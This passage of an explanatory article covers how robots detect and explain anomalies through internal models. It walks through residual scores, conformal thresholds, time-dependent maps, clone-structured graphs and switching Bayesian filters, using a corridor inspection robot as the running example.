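# Explaining anomaly alarms in autonomous robots with interpretable internal models

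## What an anomaly alarm says and what it leaves out

Anomaly detection in robotics means automatically monitoring a robot for readings or behaviour that depart from normal operation. One method uses an internal model, a learned representation from which the robot predicts its surroundings, its body or its own behaviour. A monitoring program compares these predictions with the sensor readings and raises an alarm when they differ by too much. The alarm goes to an operator, who supervises one or more robots and can stop, redirect or repair them.

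Engineers turned to learned models because nobody can list in advance everything that may go wrong. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, worked with two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. Each robot has eight cameras and takes 52 measurements of its own body at every time step. Defining every kind of failure in this data is infeasible, so they trained a model only on good behaviour and flagged anything that differed from it. But such an alarm comes with no explanation. Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen (2023), in *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection*, found that two decades of research had focused mostly on detecting anomalies accurately, leaving practitioners to work out the explanations themselves.

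### Anomaly, fault and failure

An anomaly is an observation or behaviour that departs from what a model of normal operation predicts. It need not be harmful. A fault is a defect in a component, such as a weak motor or a dirty sensor. A failure occurs when the robot does not complete its task, or completes it unsafely. The three often occur together, so people confuse them, but each can occur alone.

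NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft marked as not yet approved, gives examples of two of the cases. A spacecraft may show an unusual power signature but lose no function, which is an anomaly without a failure. A cryogenic cooler may run out of coolant on the expected date and stop cooling, which is a failure without an anomaly or a fault. A fault can also exist without an anomaly or a failure. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault "dormant" until it causes an error in the system's state. For example, a broken reverse gear is dormant in a robot that has only driven forwards.

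Fields use the word "failure" differently. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a failure as a permanent interruption of a required function, so a robot that misreads one gauge and recovers has not failed. Robotics papers tend to be looser. Ward and colleagues, for example, write of "anomalous failures" as a single thing.

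### From prediction to score

The examples that follow use an invented robot that drives on two powered wheels along a corridor in an industrial plant and reads gauges on the wall. It carries a laser scanner that measures the distance to walls and objects. Its internal model predicts the next laser scan and wheel speeds from the last few seconds of sensor readings and motor commands.

At each moment $t$ the robot has a prediction $\hat{x}_t$ and an observation $x_t$. The residual is the difference between them:

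$$r_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$$

The residual has many components, one for each laser beam and each wheel. An anomaly score combines them into one number that measures how far the present situation is from normal operation. The simplest choice is the average of the squared components, and Ward and colleagues used a score of this kind. Their internal model is a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state of the robot and its surroundings from past states and actions. They trained it only on normal runs, so it predicts well only in situations like those runs. They also tried a score that doesn't use the residual. The network outputs a spread with each prediction, and the score is the average spread. It rises when the recent past is unlike the training runs, even before the next observation arrives.

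Plain squared error ignores the fact that some residuals normally vary together. The Mahalanobis distance, one of the scores that Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, tried on a real inspection robot, corrects for this. With $\mu$ the mean residual over normal runs and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix (a table of how much each component varies and how strongly each pair varies together), it is

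$$D(r) = \sqrt{(r-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (r-\mu)}$$

Some authors use the square, $D^2$, and the formula works equally well for a network's internal variables in place of residuals.

Suppose the corridor robot's two wheel-speed residuals each have mean zero and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9 because the floor and the battery affect both wheels alike. If both wheels turn 2 units faster than predicted, $D$ is about 2.1. If the left wheel turns 2 units too fast and the right wheel 2 units too slow, $D$ is about 8.9, because this combination is rare in normal driving, although the plain squared error is the same in both cases. $D$ is also 8.9 if the right wheel is too fast and the left too slow, so an operator cannot tell from the score which wheel to inspect.

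### Setting the threshold

An alarm needs a threshold, and an older method sets it at a fixed margin from the average over normal runs. *Robot Introspection with Bayesian Nonparametric Vector Autoregressive Hidden Markov Models*, a 2017 paper on manipulation skills, computed how likely each run was under a model of correct execution and flagged a run when that likelihood fell more than $k$ standard deviations below the training average. An engineer has to pick $k$, and without further assumptions about the data, no choice of $k$ gives a known false alarm rate.

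Conformal calibration removes the guesswork, under one condition. The engineer sets aside some normal runs that played no part in training, computes the score of each, and sorts the scores. If the next run is also normal, and comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to land at any place in that order. With 99 calibration runs, the new score has 100 possible places. Put the threshold at the 95th-smallest calibration score, and a normal run exceeds it only by landing in one of the top five places, which happens 5% of the time. The general formula, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives it for $n$ calibration scores and a tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, is

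$$\text{threshold} = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

Here $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest calibration score, and the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95, as in the example.

The shape of the score distribution does not matter, and the method needs no examples of failure.

A patrol contains thousands of time steps, and any of them could trigger a false alarm. Ward and colleagues therefore smoothed the score over time and kept only its maximum for each run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes the maximum as simple but conservative, and other systems let the threshold vary over the course of a run. With either design, the guarantee can apply to whole runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines the false-alarm rate as the probability of a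 false alarm at any point during a new successful run. At a rate of 5%, a robot that makes twenty patrols a day would still raise one false alarm a day on average.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, for a few reasons:

- It is an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration runs and a target of 10%, *A Gentle Introduction* puts the actual rate typically between 8% and 12%. Ho and colleagues had 45 successful runs for calibration, and by the same formula the actual rate would then have a standard deviation of about four percentage points.
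- The condition behind it, exchangeability, means that the order of the runs carries no information. Ward and colleagues point out that hardware wear, sensor drift and changed surroundings all break it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates on familiar tasks and claims only approximate validity on new ones.
- Implementations cut corners. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the small correction from $n$ to $n+1$ and accordingly treats its error level as approximate.
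- It covers false alarms only. A useless score, one that ignores the robot altogether, can satisfy it while missing nearly every anomaly. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) mentions work that calibrates the miss rate instead, but that takes examples of unsafe behaviour.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers evaluate an anomaly score by testing it on cases labelled normal or anomalous. Recall is the share of anomalous cases that raise an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that come from anomalous cases. Papers also often use four other measures.

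| Measure | Definition | Changes with the threshold? | Changes with the rarity of anomalies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Normal cases with an alarm, divided by all normal cases | Yes | No |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | Yes | Yes |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect | No | No |
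| Average precision | Precision averaged over all levels of recall, as the threshold falls | No | Yes |

The last column matters most in practice. A detector that catches 9 of 10 anomalous patrols and raises false alarms on 5% of 1,000 normal ones has an AUROC of at least 0.85. Yet an operator who answers its 59 alarms will find nothing wrong in 50 of them, so its precision is 15% and its F1 is 0.26.

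All these numbers also depend on who applied the labels. Li and colleagues distinguish the anomalies that users want to catch from those that a detector can capture. For example, a bank wants to catch fraud, but its detector may capture only unusually large payments or payments from new places.

### One alarm, three causes

Halfway down the corridor, the invented robot's score crosses the threshold. Consider three possible causes.

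The alarm may be caused by a worn wheel that is slipping. The robot then covers less ground than the model predicts, so the laser scan no longer fits the predicted position. The operator should slow or stop the robot, distrust its position estimate, and send it for repair. Another possible cause is that somebody moved a shelf. In that case the robot works properly and can drive around the shelf once its map is updated. Dirt may also cover part of the scanner's window. The robot should then stop until someone cleans the window, because the scanner may miss a person in the way.

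The worn wheel, the dirty scanner and the moved shelf are all anomalies, and none is a failure yet. Only the first two are faults. An operator who mistakes the dirt for a shelf will approve a map showing an obstacle that isn't there and send the robot on with a defective scanner. If the operator mistakes the shelf for dirt, they will stop a working robot and send a technician to clean a scanner window that is already clean.

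Ward and colleagues simulated a robot that pushes a blue T-shaped block into a slot. In some runs they recoloured the block orange or green, and in others they halved the friction or removed it. Their uncertainty score generally rose for both kinds of change, which is a success for detection. But only the friction changes affect the physics of the task, and a high score could result from either kind.

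Ho and colleagues wanted the alarm to lead to an action, and argued that detecting unfamiliar input is not enough for that. Using gauge-reading videos from a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, they trained one model on successful readings and another on known failures, each with its own conformal threshold. A video that fits only the success model counts as a success, one that fits only the failure model as a known failure, and one that fits neither as an anomaly. They report over 90% accuracy, but the whole dataset is 290 videos of about ten seconds from two sites, so the figure may not carry over to other plants. In their scheme, the anomalies (glare, shadow and blur) are safer than the known failures because the robot reports no reading, whereas a known failure such as a half-hidden gauge can produce a wrong reading that looks valid. The scheme does not distinguish between kinds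 of anomaly, although glare and blur may well need different remedies.

### The safety argument for explanations

The case for attaching an explanation to the alarm has five premises:

1. Several causes can push the same score past the same threshold.
2. Those causes call for different responses, and a wrong response can do harm.
3. The internal model holds information that separates the causes, and some method can report it accurately.
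4. The report reaches the operator while there is still time to act.
5. The operator chooses better with the report than with the bare alarm.

If all five premises hold, explained alarms make the robot safer. The two-wheel arithmetic and the block-pushing experiment support premise 1, and the corridor illustrates premise 2. Premise 3 is a technical matter that depends on the model; one common approach divides the score among the variables that contributed to it. On premise 4, NASA describes a race between the spread of a failure's effects and the time it takes to detect, locate and respond to them. It counts the people involved as part of the response mechanism, so even a good explanation can't help prevent a collision two seconds away if it takes a minute to read.

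Premise 5 is the most open to doubt, because it concerns people and no improvement to the model can guarantee it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations too readily, with no guarantee that the explanations were accurate. That study concerned machine-learning tools, not robot control rooms, so it doesn't measure how operators would respond, but it suggests that explanations could make matters worse. An operator who would go and look after a bare alarm may not do so if the alarm comes with a confident message about a moved shelf.

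In a quiet corridor, stopping the robot at every alarm is probably right for the first few seconds, and the operator needs no explanation to do it. The explanation matters afterwards, when someone has to decide whether the robot may continue. Each false alarm increases the pressure to let it continue without checking.

### Built-in and fitted explanations

An explanation can come from the detector's own structure or from a separate method. In the corridor robot, an interpretable model might have one variable for the left wheel's grip and another for the scanner's reliability, and the alarm would include their values. An opaque detector has thousands of unnamed internal numbers, so a separate, "post-hoc" method probes the finished detector and estimates which inputs drove the score.

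Even when a model's variables have built-in meanings, Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verification like any other. Their example is attention, a component of language models. Researchers had read attention weights as direct explanations until later tests cast doubt on that reading. A robot's model can go wrong in a similar way. If the variable named "left wheel grip" is the easiest one to adjust when predictions fail, the model may change it to compensate for errors caused by dirt on the scanner, and the variable would then no longer measure grip alone, despite its name.

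The operator needs a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually caused the alarm, and not just a plausible one that sounds right. An explanation can have either property without the other. One that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous because, as *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes, it can deceive users about how a model works. Suppose the alarm message names the left wheel as the cause, but the score actually rose because of twenty laser beams. Wheels on this robot do wear out, so the operator has no reason to doubt the message.

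Good performance by operators also doesn't prove that explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Researchers have to test faithfulness separately, and only indirect tests are possible. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful and propose asking how faithful a method is and for which inputs.

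Even a perfectly faithful explanation can fail to identify the cause of an alarm. "Twenty laser beams on the left returned shorter distances than predicted" may be exactly why the score rose, but either a moved shelf or a dirty window could have caused those readings.

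## Learned maps that notice when a place is not as expected

An alarm such as "twenty laser beams returned shorter distances than predicted" is more useful to an operator if it also gives the place, the time, and what the robot normally finds there. A learned map can supply all three. It records what each place usually looks like, and the robot compares its current view with that record.

Frequency Map Enhancement (FreMEn) is a learned map that assumes the robot's position is known and learns how each part of the map changes over hours and days. A clone-structured cognitive graph, another kind of learned map, assumes the world is fixed and infers where the robot is. An unexpected view can therefore be explained only by a change in the place if the robot uses FreMEn, and only by a sensor error or the robot being somewhere else if it uses the graph.

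### A map that depends on the time of day

An ordinary robot map divides space into cells and gives each cell one probability of being occupied. If a door closes, the robot revises the number for that cell, and the open state gradually fades from the map. Krajník, Pulido Fentanes and colleagues, in *Spectral Analysis for Long-Term Robotic Mapping*, replaced the single number with a function of time. Their method works on anything that has two states, such as a cell that is occupied or free, or a door that is open or closed. For each such item the robot

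1. records the state at every visit, as a series of ones and zeros;
2. applies a Fourier transform, which breaks the series down into regular cycles and gives the strength and timing of each;
3. keeps the few strongest cycles and drops the rest;
4. adds those cycles back together to get a probability for any past or future moment.

Krajník, Pulido Fentanes and colleagues, in *Frequency Map Enhancement*, an overview of the method's uses, write the result as

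$$p(t) = p_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \cos(\omega_j t + \varphi_j)$$

Here $p_0$ is the average probability, and each term is one cycle with strength $p_j$, frequency $\omega_j$ and time offset $\varphi_j$. The robot clips the result to between 0 and 1.

Too many cycles can make a model's predictions worse. For the spectral-analysis paper, a robot watched an office doorway for a week, taking 30 readings a second. A model with fifteen cycles reproduced the 18 million readings with 95% accuracy, but models with two or three best predicted two days of the following week, because models with more cycles fit the first week too closely.

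Suppose the corridor robot has learned a single daily cycle for a door, and the probability that the door is open is $0.5 + 0.45\cos(2\pi(t-13)/24)$, with $t$ in hours. This probability is 0.95 at 1 p.m. and 0.05 at 1 a.m. If the robot finds the door open at 2 a.m., when the probability is about 0.065, it can report the door, the time and the expected state, which was "closed" with 93% confidence. At 7 p.m. the probability is 0.5, so neither state would justify an alarm.

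The natural rule is to raise an alarm when the model gave the opposite of the observed state a probability above a chosen confidence level $c$. The formula printed in the spectral-analysis paper tests only whether $p(t)$ exceeds $c$. Taken literally, with $c$ at 0.9, it would also flag an occupied cell that had an 85% chance of being occupied. Krajník and colleagues probably did not intend this, since they write that a higher $c$ makes the detector less sensitive.

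Krajník and colleagues tested the alarms on real data from a mobile robot that visited three areas of a robotics laboratory every five minutes for a week and checked its camera image for people. With $c$ at 90%, the model flagged somebody entering at night and a sudden absence of people around the time of a meeting. It classified a person present on Monday morning as normal in one area and anomalous in the other two. This is weak evidence because the researchers built the model from the whole week and then looked for anomalies in the same week, and they give no recall or false-alarm rate. The week also contained only one Monday, so the model could not separate a weekly habit from a one-off event.

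FreMEn later ran on robots in daily use. *Long-Term Autonomy of Mobile Robots in Changing Environments* (Krajník, 2018) reprints an account of STRANDS, a European project whose robots worked in an office building and a care home for a combined 104 days. The office robots had to raise alerts about prohibited or unusual events. *Warped Hypertime Representations for Long-term Autonomy of Mobile Robots* (Krajník, Vintr and colleagues, 2018) reports that the project defined an anomaly as an event at an unusual place and time, judged against past experience, rather than hard-coding a list of anomalies. The STRANDS account reports how long the robots ran without expert help and how much of that time they spent on tasks, but notes that neither figure measures the quality of the service. The figures also do not show how many of the robots' alerts were right.

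FreMEn also limits what an alarm can explain. It treats every cell as independent, so when somebody moves a shelf, the operator gets a list of surprising cells and has to recognise the shelf in them. It also handles only two-state items. Warped hypertime removes this second limit. It wraps time around a circle for each cycle, so that 23:59 and 00:01 lie next to each other, and fits a probability distribution over place, time and a quantity such as the number of people present. An alarm based on it could report "eleven people here at 3 a.m., usually none".

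Many changes in a building follow no timetable. Krajník and colleagues found that most changes in maps that robots build from two-dimensional laser scans come from objects that stay in one place for a while and then disappear. They therefore combined FreMEn with a model of how long obstacles tend to stay. Over two weeks in an open-plan office, the robot had to replan its route less and less often, though its position errors fell only marginally.

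### A graph of places that look alike

Blank walls look the same in many parts of a building, so a robot facing one cannot tell where it is from that view alone. It can often tell from the sequence of views, since a blank wall just past the stairs is a different place from one just past the lift.

*Space is a latent sequence* (Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to model the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Its clone-structured causal graph (other papers say "cognitive graph") gives every view several hidden states, called its clones. All clones of "blank wall" predict the same view, but they differ in what comes before and after. The graph is a kind of hidden Markov model, meaning that the robot never observes the states directly and each state depends only on the previous state and the action taken there.

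Learning starts with a log of the robot's actions and views from a period of wandering about. A program first reduces each view to one symbol from a fixed list. An engineer allots a number of clones to each symbol, and the program assigns random probabilities to the moves between clones. It then alternates between two steps, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation. In the first, it uses the current probabilities to work out how likely the robot was to be in each clone at each moment of the log. In the second, it re-estimates every move from those weighted counts:

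$$P(z' \mid z, a) \leftarrow \frac{\text{expected number of moves from } z \text{ to } z' \text{ under action } a}{\text{expected number of times the robot took action } a \text{ in } z}$$

Each round usually makes the log more probable and never makes it less so. Clones of the same view gradually specialise, because a clone that always leads to the stairs makes the log more probable than one that leads there half the time. In *Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference for planning in ambiguous environments*, Van de Maele, Dhoedt and colleagues (2023) add a final step that finds the most likely paths through the graph and keeps only the states on them. The robot does not need coordinates at any stage.

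The original method needs the list of symbols in advance, which a robot with a camera does not have. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues, 2026) makes the graph trainable by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. An image network then trains together with the graph and learns which images to treat as the same symbol.

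They tested this in four simulated grid worlds of 16 to 87 places. Each place showed a handwritten digit, with a new image of that digit on every visit, and many places shared the same digit. To measure state-to-place purity, they assigned each hidden state to the place where it occurred most often, then calculated how often the simulated robot was actually in that place when the state occurred. The text reports a purity of 0.95 to 1.00, but the averages in the results table range from 0.95 to 0.98. Either range is high enough for an alarm to report a place name instead of a hidden state, provided that someone has recorded the robot's true position on at least one run to match states to places.

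The graph also contained every true connection between neighbouring places, but with a low cut-off, only 16% to 44% of its connections were real. Precision rose to at least 95% after Nikzad and colleagues dropped the connections that the robot rarely used. Dropping them is sensible for drawing a map but requires care in an anomaly detector, because a rarely used connection could be an error or a real emergency route.

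FreMEn has been tested for anomaly detection on a real robot, but none of these three works tested clone-structured graphs that way. All three tested the graphs in simulation, as maps and as models of the brain.

### Belief and surprise

A robot with such a graph maintains a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state. After taking action $a_{t-1}$ it first moves the old belief along the graph, and then corrects it with the new observation $o_t$:

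$$\bar b_t(z) = \sum_{z'} P(z \mid z', a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(z'), \qquad b_t(z) = \frac{P(o_t \mid z)\, \bar b_t(z)}{\sum_{y} P(o_t \mid y)\, \bar b_t(y)}$$

The denominator on the right is the probability that the model gave to the observation before it arrived. Surprise is the negative logarithm of that number:

$$S_t = -\ln \sum_{z} P(o_t \mid z)\, \bar b_t(z)$$

Surprise is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An observation to which the model assigned probability 1 has a surprise of 0, and each halving of the probability adds 0.69 nats. The surprises over a whole run add up to the negative log-likelihood, which Nikzad and colleagues minimise in training. A graph trained on normal runs therefore already provides an anomaly score, and an engineer can set its threshold by conformal calibration.

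The published graphs first need smoothing, because each clone predicts its own view with certainty. If the robot mistakenly sees a wall even once, every place without a wall is ruled out. If it could not have reached a place with a wall, the observation has zero probability and infinite surprise. Smoothing keeps the surprise finite by giving every place a small probability of producing each wrong view.

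Suppose the corridor robot has a belief of 0.95 in place A, an open passage, and 0.05 in place B, a dead end. It sees a wall ahead. With smoothing, the probability of seeing a wall is 0.02 at A and 0.9 at B, so the model gave this observation a probability of

$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.019 + 0.045 = 0.064$$

The surprise is $-\ln 0.064$, or 2.75 nats. Belief in B rises to $0.045 / 0.064$, which is 0.70.

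The same formula works for FreMEn. The door that stood open at two in the morning had a probability of 0.065, which gives a score of 2.73 nats, almost the same as for the robot that may be lost.

### Lost robot or changed corridor

With 70% of the belief on B, the alarm message would read "I am lost", or at least "I am probably not where I thought I was", but it could not read "the corridor has changed". Every hidden state describes a place as it was during training, and updating the belief only redistributes probability among these hypotheses without adding new ones. If somebody has stacked pallets across the passage at A, the model therefore has only two explanations, that the robot is at B or that the sensor misread the view.

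An engineer can add a third state by hand, "A, but blocked", by giving it 0.01 of A's probability and setting its chance of producing a wall to 0.9. The first sight of the wall hardly helps the robot tell this state from B, because the wall is equally likely at B and at a blocked A. The robot then turns round and sees a window, which it would see with probability 0.9 at A, blocked or not, and 0.02 at B. It turns back and sees the wall again.

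| Robot sees | Two states: belief in B | Two states: surprise (nats) | Three states: belief in B | Three states: belief in "A, but blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.05 | – | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Wall ahead | 0.70 | 2.75 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Window behind | 0.05 | 1.27 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Wall ahead again | 0.70 | 2.75 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The two-state model's belief swings between A and B, and would keep doing so for as long as the robot kept turning. This is a useful warning that the model may be missing the right explanation. The three-state model assigns 86% probability to the blocked corridor after three looks.

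But the arithmetic assumes that sensor errors are independent from one look to the next. Dirt on the scanner window could violate that assumption by producing the same false wall every time the robot faces forward, and the three-state model would then assign a high probability to pallets that don't exist. It would need a fourth state for a dirty scanner, plus an action whose result distinguishes dirt from pallets. Driving forward slowly might work, because the measured distance would shrink only if the pallets were real.

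The robot also has to choose to turn round. Van de Maele and colleagues compared an agent that heads for its goal with one that scores each plan partly by how much it should reduce uncertainty about position. In a simulated room with distinctive corners, both agents always reached the goal and took about the same time. In a maze with only three tile colours, the uncertainty-reducing agent worked out its position significantly faster. It can only plan to distinguish between hypotheses that its model contains, so it would not go and check for pallets unless somebody had included them in the model.

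The simulated agent of Raju and colleagues can detect, in a limited way, that a corridor has changed. When a planned move fails, the agent treats the way as blocked and plans a new route from where it is. This depends on the agent having correctly estimated its position.

FreMEn makes the opposite mistake. If the robot's position estimate is off by a metre, FreMEn compares each cell with the record of a different cell and reports a changed world. Krajník and colleagues reduced this problem in the laboratory by aligning the scans with one another before building the map. The STRANDS robots reset their position estimate every time they docked to charge, so drift could build up only between charges. An operator could therefore treat a mismatch one minute after leaving the dock as more likely to be a real change than one after three hours of driving. If every wall appears to have shifted the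 same way, the position estimate is probably wrong, whereas a single cluster of odd cells suggests that an object has moved.

### When the map learns the anomaly

A map used for months must be updated as the place changes, or the robot will raise an alarm about the same shelf on every patrol. These updates risk making an anomaly part of the map and erasing the evidence of it.

*From reactive to cognitive* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents BSC-Nav, a navigation system built around a memory of places. It stores visual features, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from patches of the camera image, according to how surprising they are. The system divides space into small cubes, each of which holds a limited number of features. The surprise of a new feature is its average distance from the features already stored in and around its cube, not a negative log probability.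 If this average exceeds 0.5, the robot stores the new feature. When a cube is full, the new feature replaces the least surprising one in it.

Suppose a cube and its neighbours hold one feature, and a moved shelf produces a new one at a distance of 0.8. The surprise is 0.8, and the robot stores the new feature. The next image of the same shelf has distances of 0.8 and 0, which average 0.4, so the shelf no longer counts as surprising after one image. The average can also err in the other direction. If the memory holds three features that are all 0.9 apart, a view identical to one of them scores 0.6 and counts as surprising, although the robot has seen it before. This does little harm when the robot is deciding what to store, but the average would be a poor anomaly score. The smallest distance would probably work better.

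Ruan and colleagues ran BSC-Nav on a real robot, which made 75 trips to targets in a two-storey indoor space and reached every target on at least three of five attempts. These trips tested the memory as a map, but not whether the surprise score detects anomalies. The system also takes the robot's position as given, so it would attribute a position error to the scene, as FreMEn does.

Map designs differ in how much evidence they keep after an update. BSC-Nav tends to keep unusual features, but its published definition includes no timestamps for them, so an operator could not find out when the shelf moved. *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (2026) describes a strategy that keeps less of the old record. After each trip, the robot permanently deletes the map features with the worst scores and replaces them with features from the current view.

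FreMEn has the best records of the three. Whenever an observed state differs from the predicted one, the robot adds the time to a list of exceptions. Together, the stored cycles and the exceptions reproduce the whole history exactly, and 80 intervals were enough for the week at the office door. But the list normally shrinks when the robot refits its cycles to newer data, because the new cycles explain some of the old exceptions. If a fire door has stood open every night for a month, the refitted model predicts that it will be open, so the earlier readings remain but no longer count as anomalies. Krajník and colleagues mention fitting the model only to recent data, which would make it forget older observations, but they leave that option for other work.

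A robot can update its map without losing the evidence of a surprise if it first records the prediction, the observation and the surprise score. But a log of alarms won't catch a fault that develops slowly. If dirt builds up on the scanner over several weeks, each patrol differs only a little from the last, each update adds that difference to the map, and the score may never cross the alarm threshold. The updates also make the threshold less reliable, because it was calibrated on scores from an older version of the map. One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the map from a day when a technician had checked the scanner, and to compare new readings with both the copy and the current map. Comparing with the frozen copy will raise more alarms about moved furniture, but it will also reveal the gradual loss of the scanner's view.

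## Probabilistic models with named states and sensor trust

A map-based alarm reveals little about a fault in the robot itself, because dirt on the scanner or a worn wheel looks like a change in the corridor. Probabilistic models of the robot's own behaviour also cover its motion, motors and sensors. They compute a separate residual for each level of the model or each sensor, so an operator can see which residual rose.

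### Normal driving as a set of states

A group around Carlo Regazzoni and Lucio Marcenaro at the University of Genoa developed one family of these models for vehicles, mostly between 2018 and 2022. The models are switching dynamic Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities, and a dynamic one also links their values at one moment to their values at the next. A switching network changes between simple motion models depending on a discrete state, such as "driving straight along the north wall".

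Thekke Kanapram, Marin-Plaza and colleagues (2020), in *Self-awareness in intelligent vehicles*, trained networks of this kind on two autonomous campus vehicles called iCabs, which drove four laps around a building, one behind the other. Training turns the laps into a model in five steps:

1. A simple filter predicts that every reading will stay as it is. Its error is the rate of change of the reading, and the program stores the two together.
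2. A clustering algorithm groups similar readings, and separately groups similar rates of change. It chooses the number of groups itself.
3. Each pair of groups that occurs at the same moment becomes one discrete state.
4. Each state $s$ gets its own motion model, $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_s \Delta t + w_k$, where $u_s$ is the average rate of change in that state, $\Delta t$ the time step and $w_k$ random noise.
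5. The program counts how often each state follows each other state, which gives a table of transition probabilities.

On a new drive, a Markov jump particle filter tracks the state and the readings. It keeps many guesses, or particles, about the current discrete state. Each guess has a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy readings, which predicts the next reading from that state's motion model. When the reading arrives, guesses whose predictions were close to it gain weight. The guesses then move to new states according to the transition table.

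The filter can raise two kinds of alarm. At the continuous level it compares the predicted distribution $p$ of the next reading with the distribution $q$ that the sensors support, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \int \sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}\,dx}$$

$H$ is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. At the discrete level, the filter compares the states the transition table predicted with the states the new reading supports. If the corridor robot drives straight on where it has always turned left, its speed and heading may look ordinary at each moment, but its states are in the wrong order, so the discrete signal should rise.

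### Which signals rise together

Thekke Kanapram and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four pairs of readings. They tested the models on an emergency stop for a crossing pedestrian and on a swerve around a standing one.

| Readings in the model | Alarm at the emergency stop? | Alarm at the swerve? |
|---|---|---|
| Position (x and y) | No | Yes |
| Steering and speed | No | Yes |
| Steering and motor power | Yes | Yes |
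| Speed and motor power | Yes | No |

An operator who sees all four signals can tell a stop from a swerve, but one who sees only a combined score can't. The position signal gave no alarm at the stop because a vehicle that stops on its usual path is still in a usual place. It is harder to explain why the steering-and-speed model also gave no alarm. Thekke Kanapram and colleagues expected this result because steering hardly changes during a stop, but speed falls to zero, so steering can't be the whole explanation.

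The thresholds also need care. The longer 2020 paper used 0.3. A shorter paper with the same main title, Kanapram, Marin-Plaza and colleagues (2020), *Self-Awareness In Intelligent Vehicles*, used 0.4 because normal driving averaged about 0.2. Both papers count small departures from the usual path as detected, although these also scored only about 0.2, below both thresholds.

Thekke Kanapram and colleagues gave each of two vehicles its own model and also recorded which positions of the two normally occur together. When a pedestrian stopped only the rear vehicle, the anomaly signal from the front vehicle's model stayed low, but the joint signal rose. The joint signal shows that the combination of positions is unusual, but the vehicles' own signals are needed to find out which of them stopped.

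For camera images, *Emergent self-awareness in multi-sensor physical agents* (Slavic, 2024) uses a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests an object or motion that the network has never seen. If the reconstruction is good but the prediction is bad, the robot is probably seeing something familiar in an unexpected situation. For example, an iCab that had already learned to brake did so for a pedestrian at a spot where it had always driven on. The discrete signal responds to an unusual order of events. In video from an underground station, an arriving train caused large pixel errors because it filled much of the picture, but the discrete signal stayed low because trains normally arrive at that point in the sequence.

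On the swerve, a U-turn and the emergency stop, the image-prediction signal had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 and the discrete signal 0.77 to 0.81. The levels are not independent. Slavic warns that when images differ greatly from the training images, the compressed numbers lose their meaning, and this alone may raise the discrete signal. So if every signal is high, the operator can't conclude that the order of events was wrong. In the U-turn test, the camera model mostly failed to react to the pedestrian, who blended into the background.

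### Turning, accelerating and drifting sideways

A discrete alarm shows that the vehicle's behaviour is out of order but not what is odd about its motion. *Interpretable Anomaly Detection Using A Generalized Markov Jump Particle Filter* (Marcenaro, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2021) introduced a filter that addresses this by dividing motion into parts. Slavic's thesis gives the full method.

The older filter gives each state a constant velocity, so it has to cut a bend into many short straight pieces or else predict it badly. The generalized filter also estimates how sharply the vehicle is turning and how much it is accelerating, and clusters the training data on these quantities together with position and velocity. Each state $s$ then has a centre of rotation $r_s$, an average speed $\bar v_s$ and a direction of turn $o_s$ (+1 for anticlockwise, −1 for clockwise). From position $z_t$ the predicted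 velocity is

$$v_{t+1} = o_s\, \bar v_s\, \frac{R\,(z_t - r_s)}{\lVert z_t - r_s \rVert}$$

where $R$ rotates a vector by a quarter turn anticlockwise. The vehicle should move at right angles to the line from the centre of rotation, so one state can cover a whole bend.

A second filter tracks the prediction error at right angles to the predicted motion. If the corridor robot was predicted to drive 1 m straight ahead but moved 0.95 m forward and 0.10 m to the left, its sideways error is 0.10 m. Slavic associates a sideways oscillation with an uncertain or drowsy driver. In the corridor robot, it could come from a worn wheel, but also from a detour around a shelf.

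The filter learned normal laps from an iCab and then processed three unusual drives:

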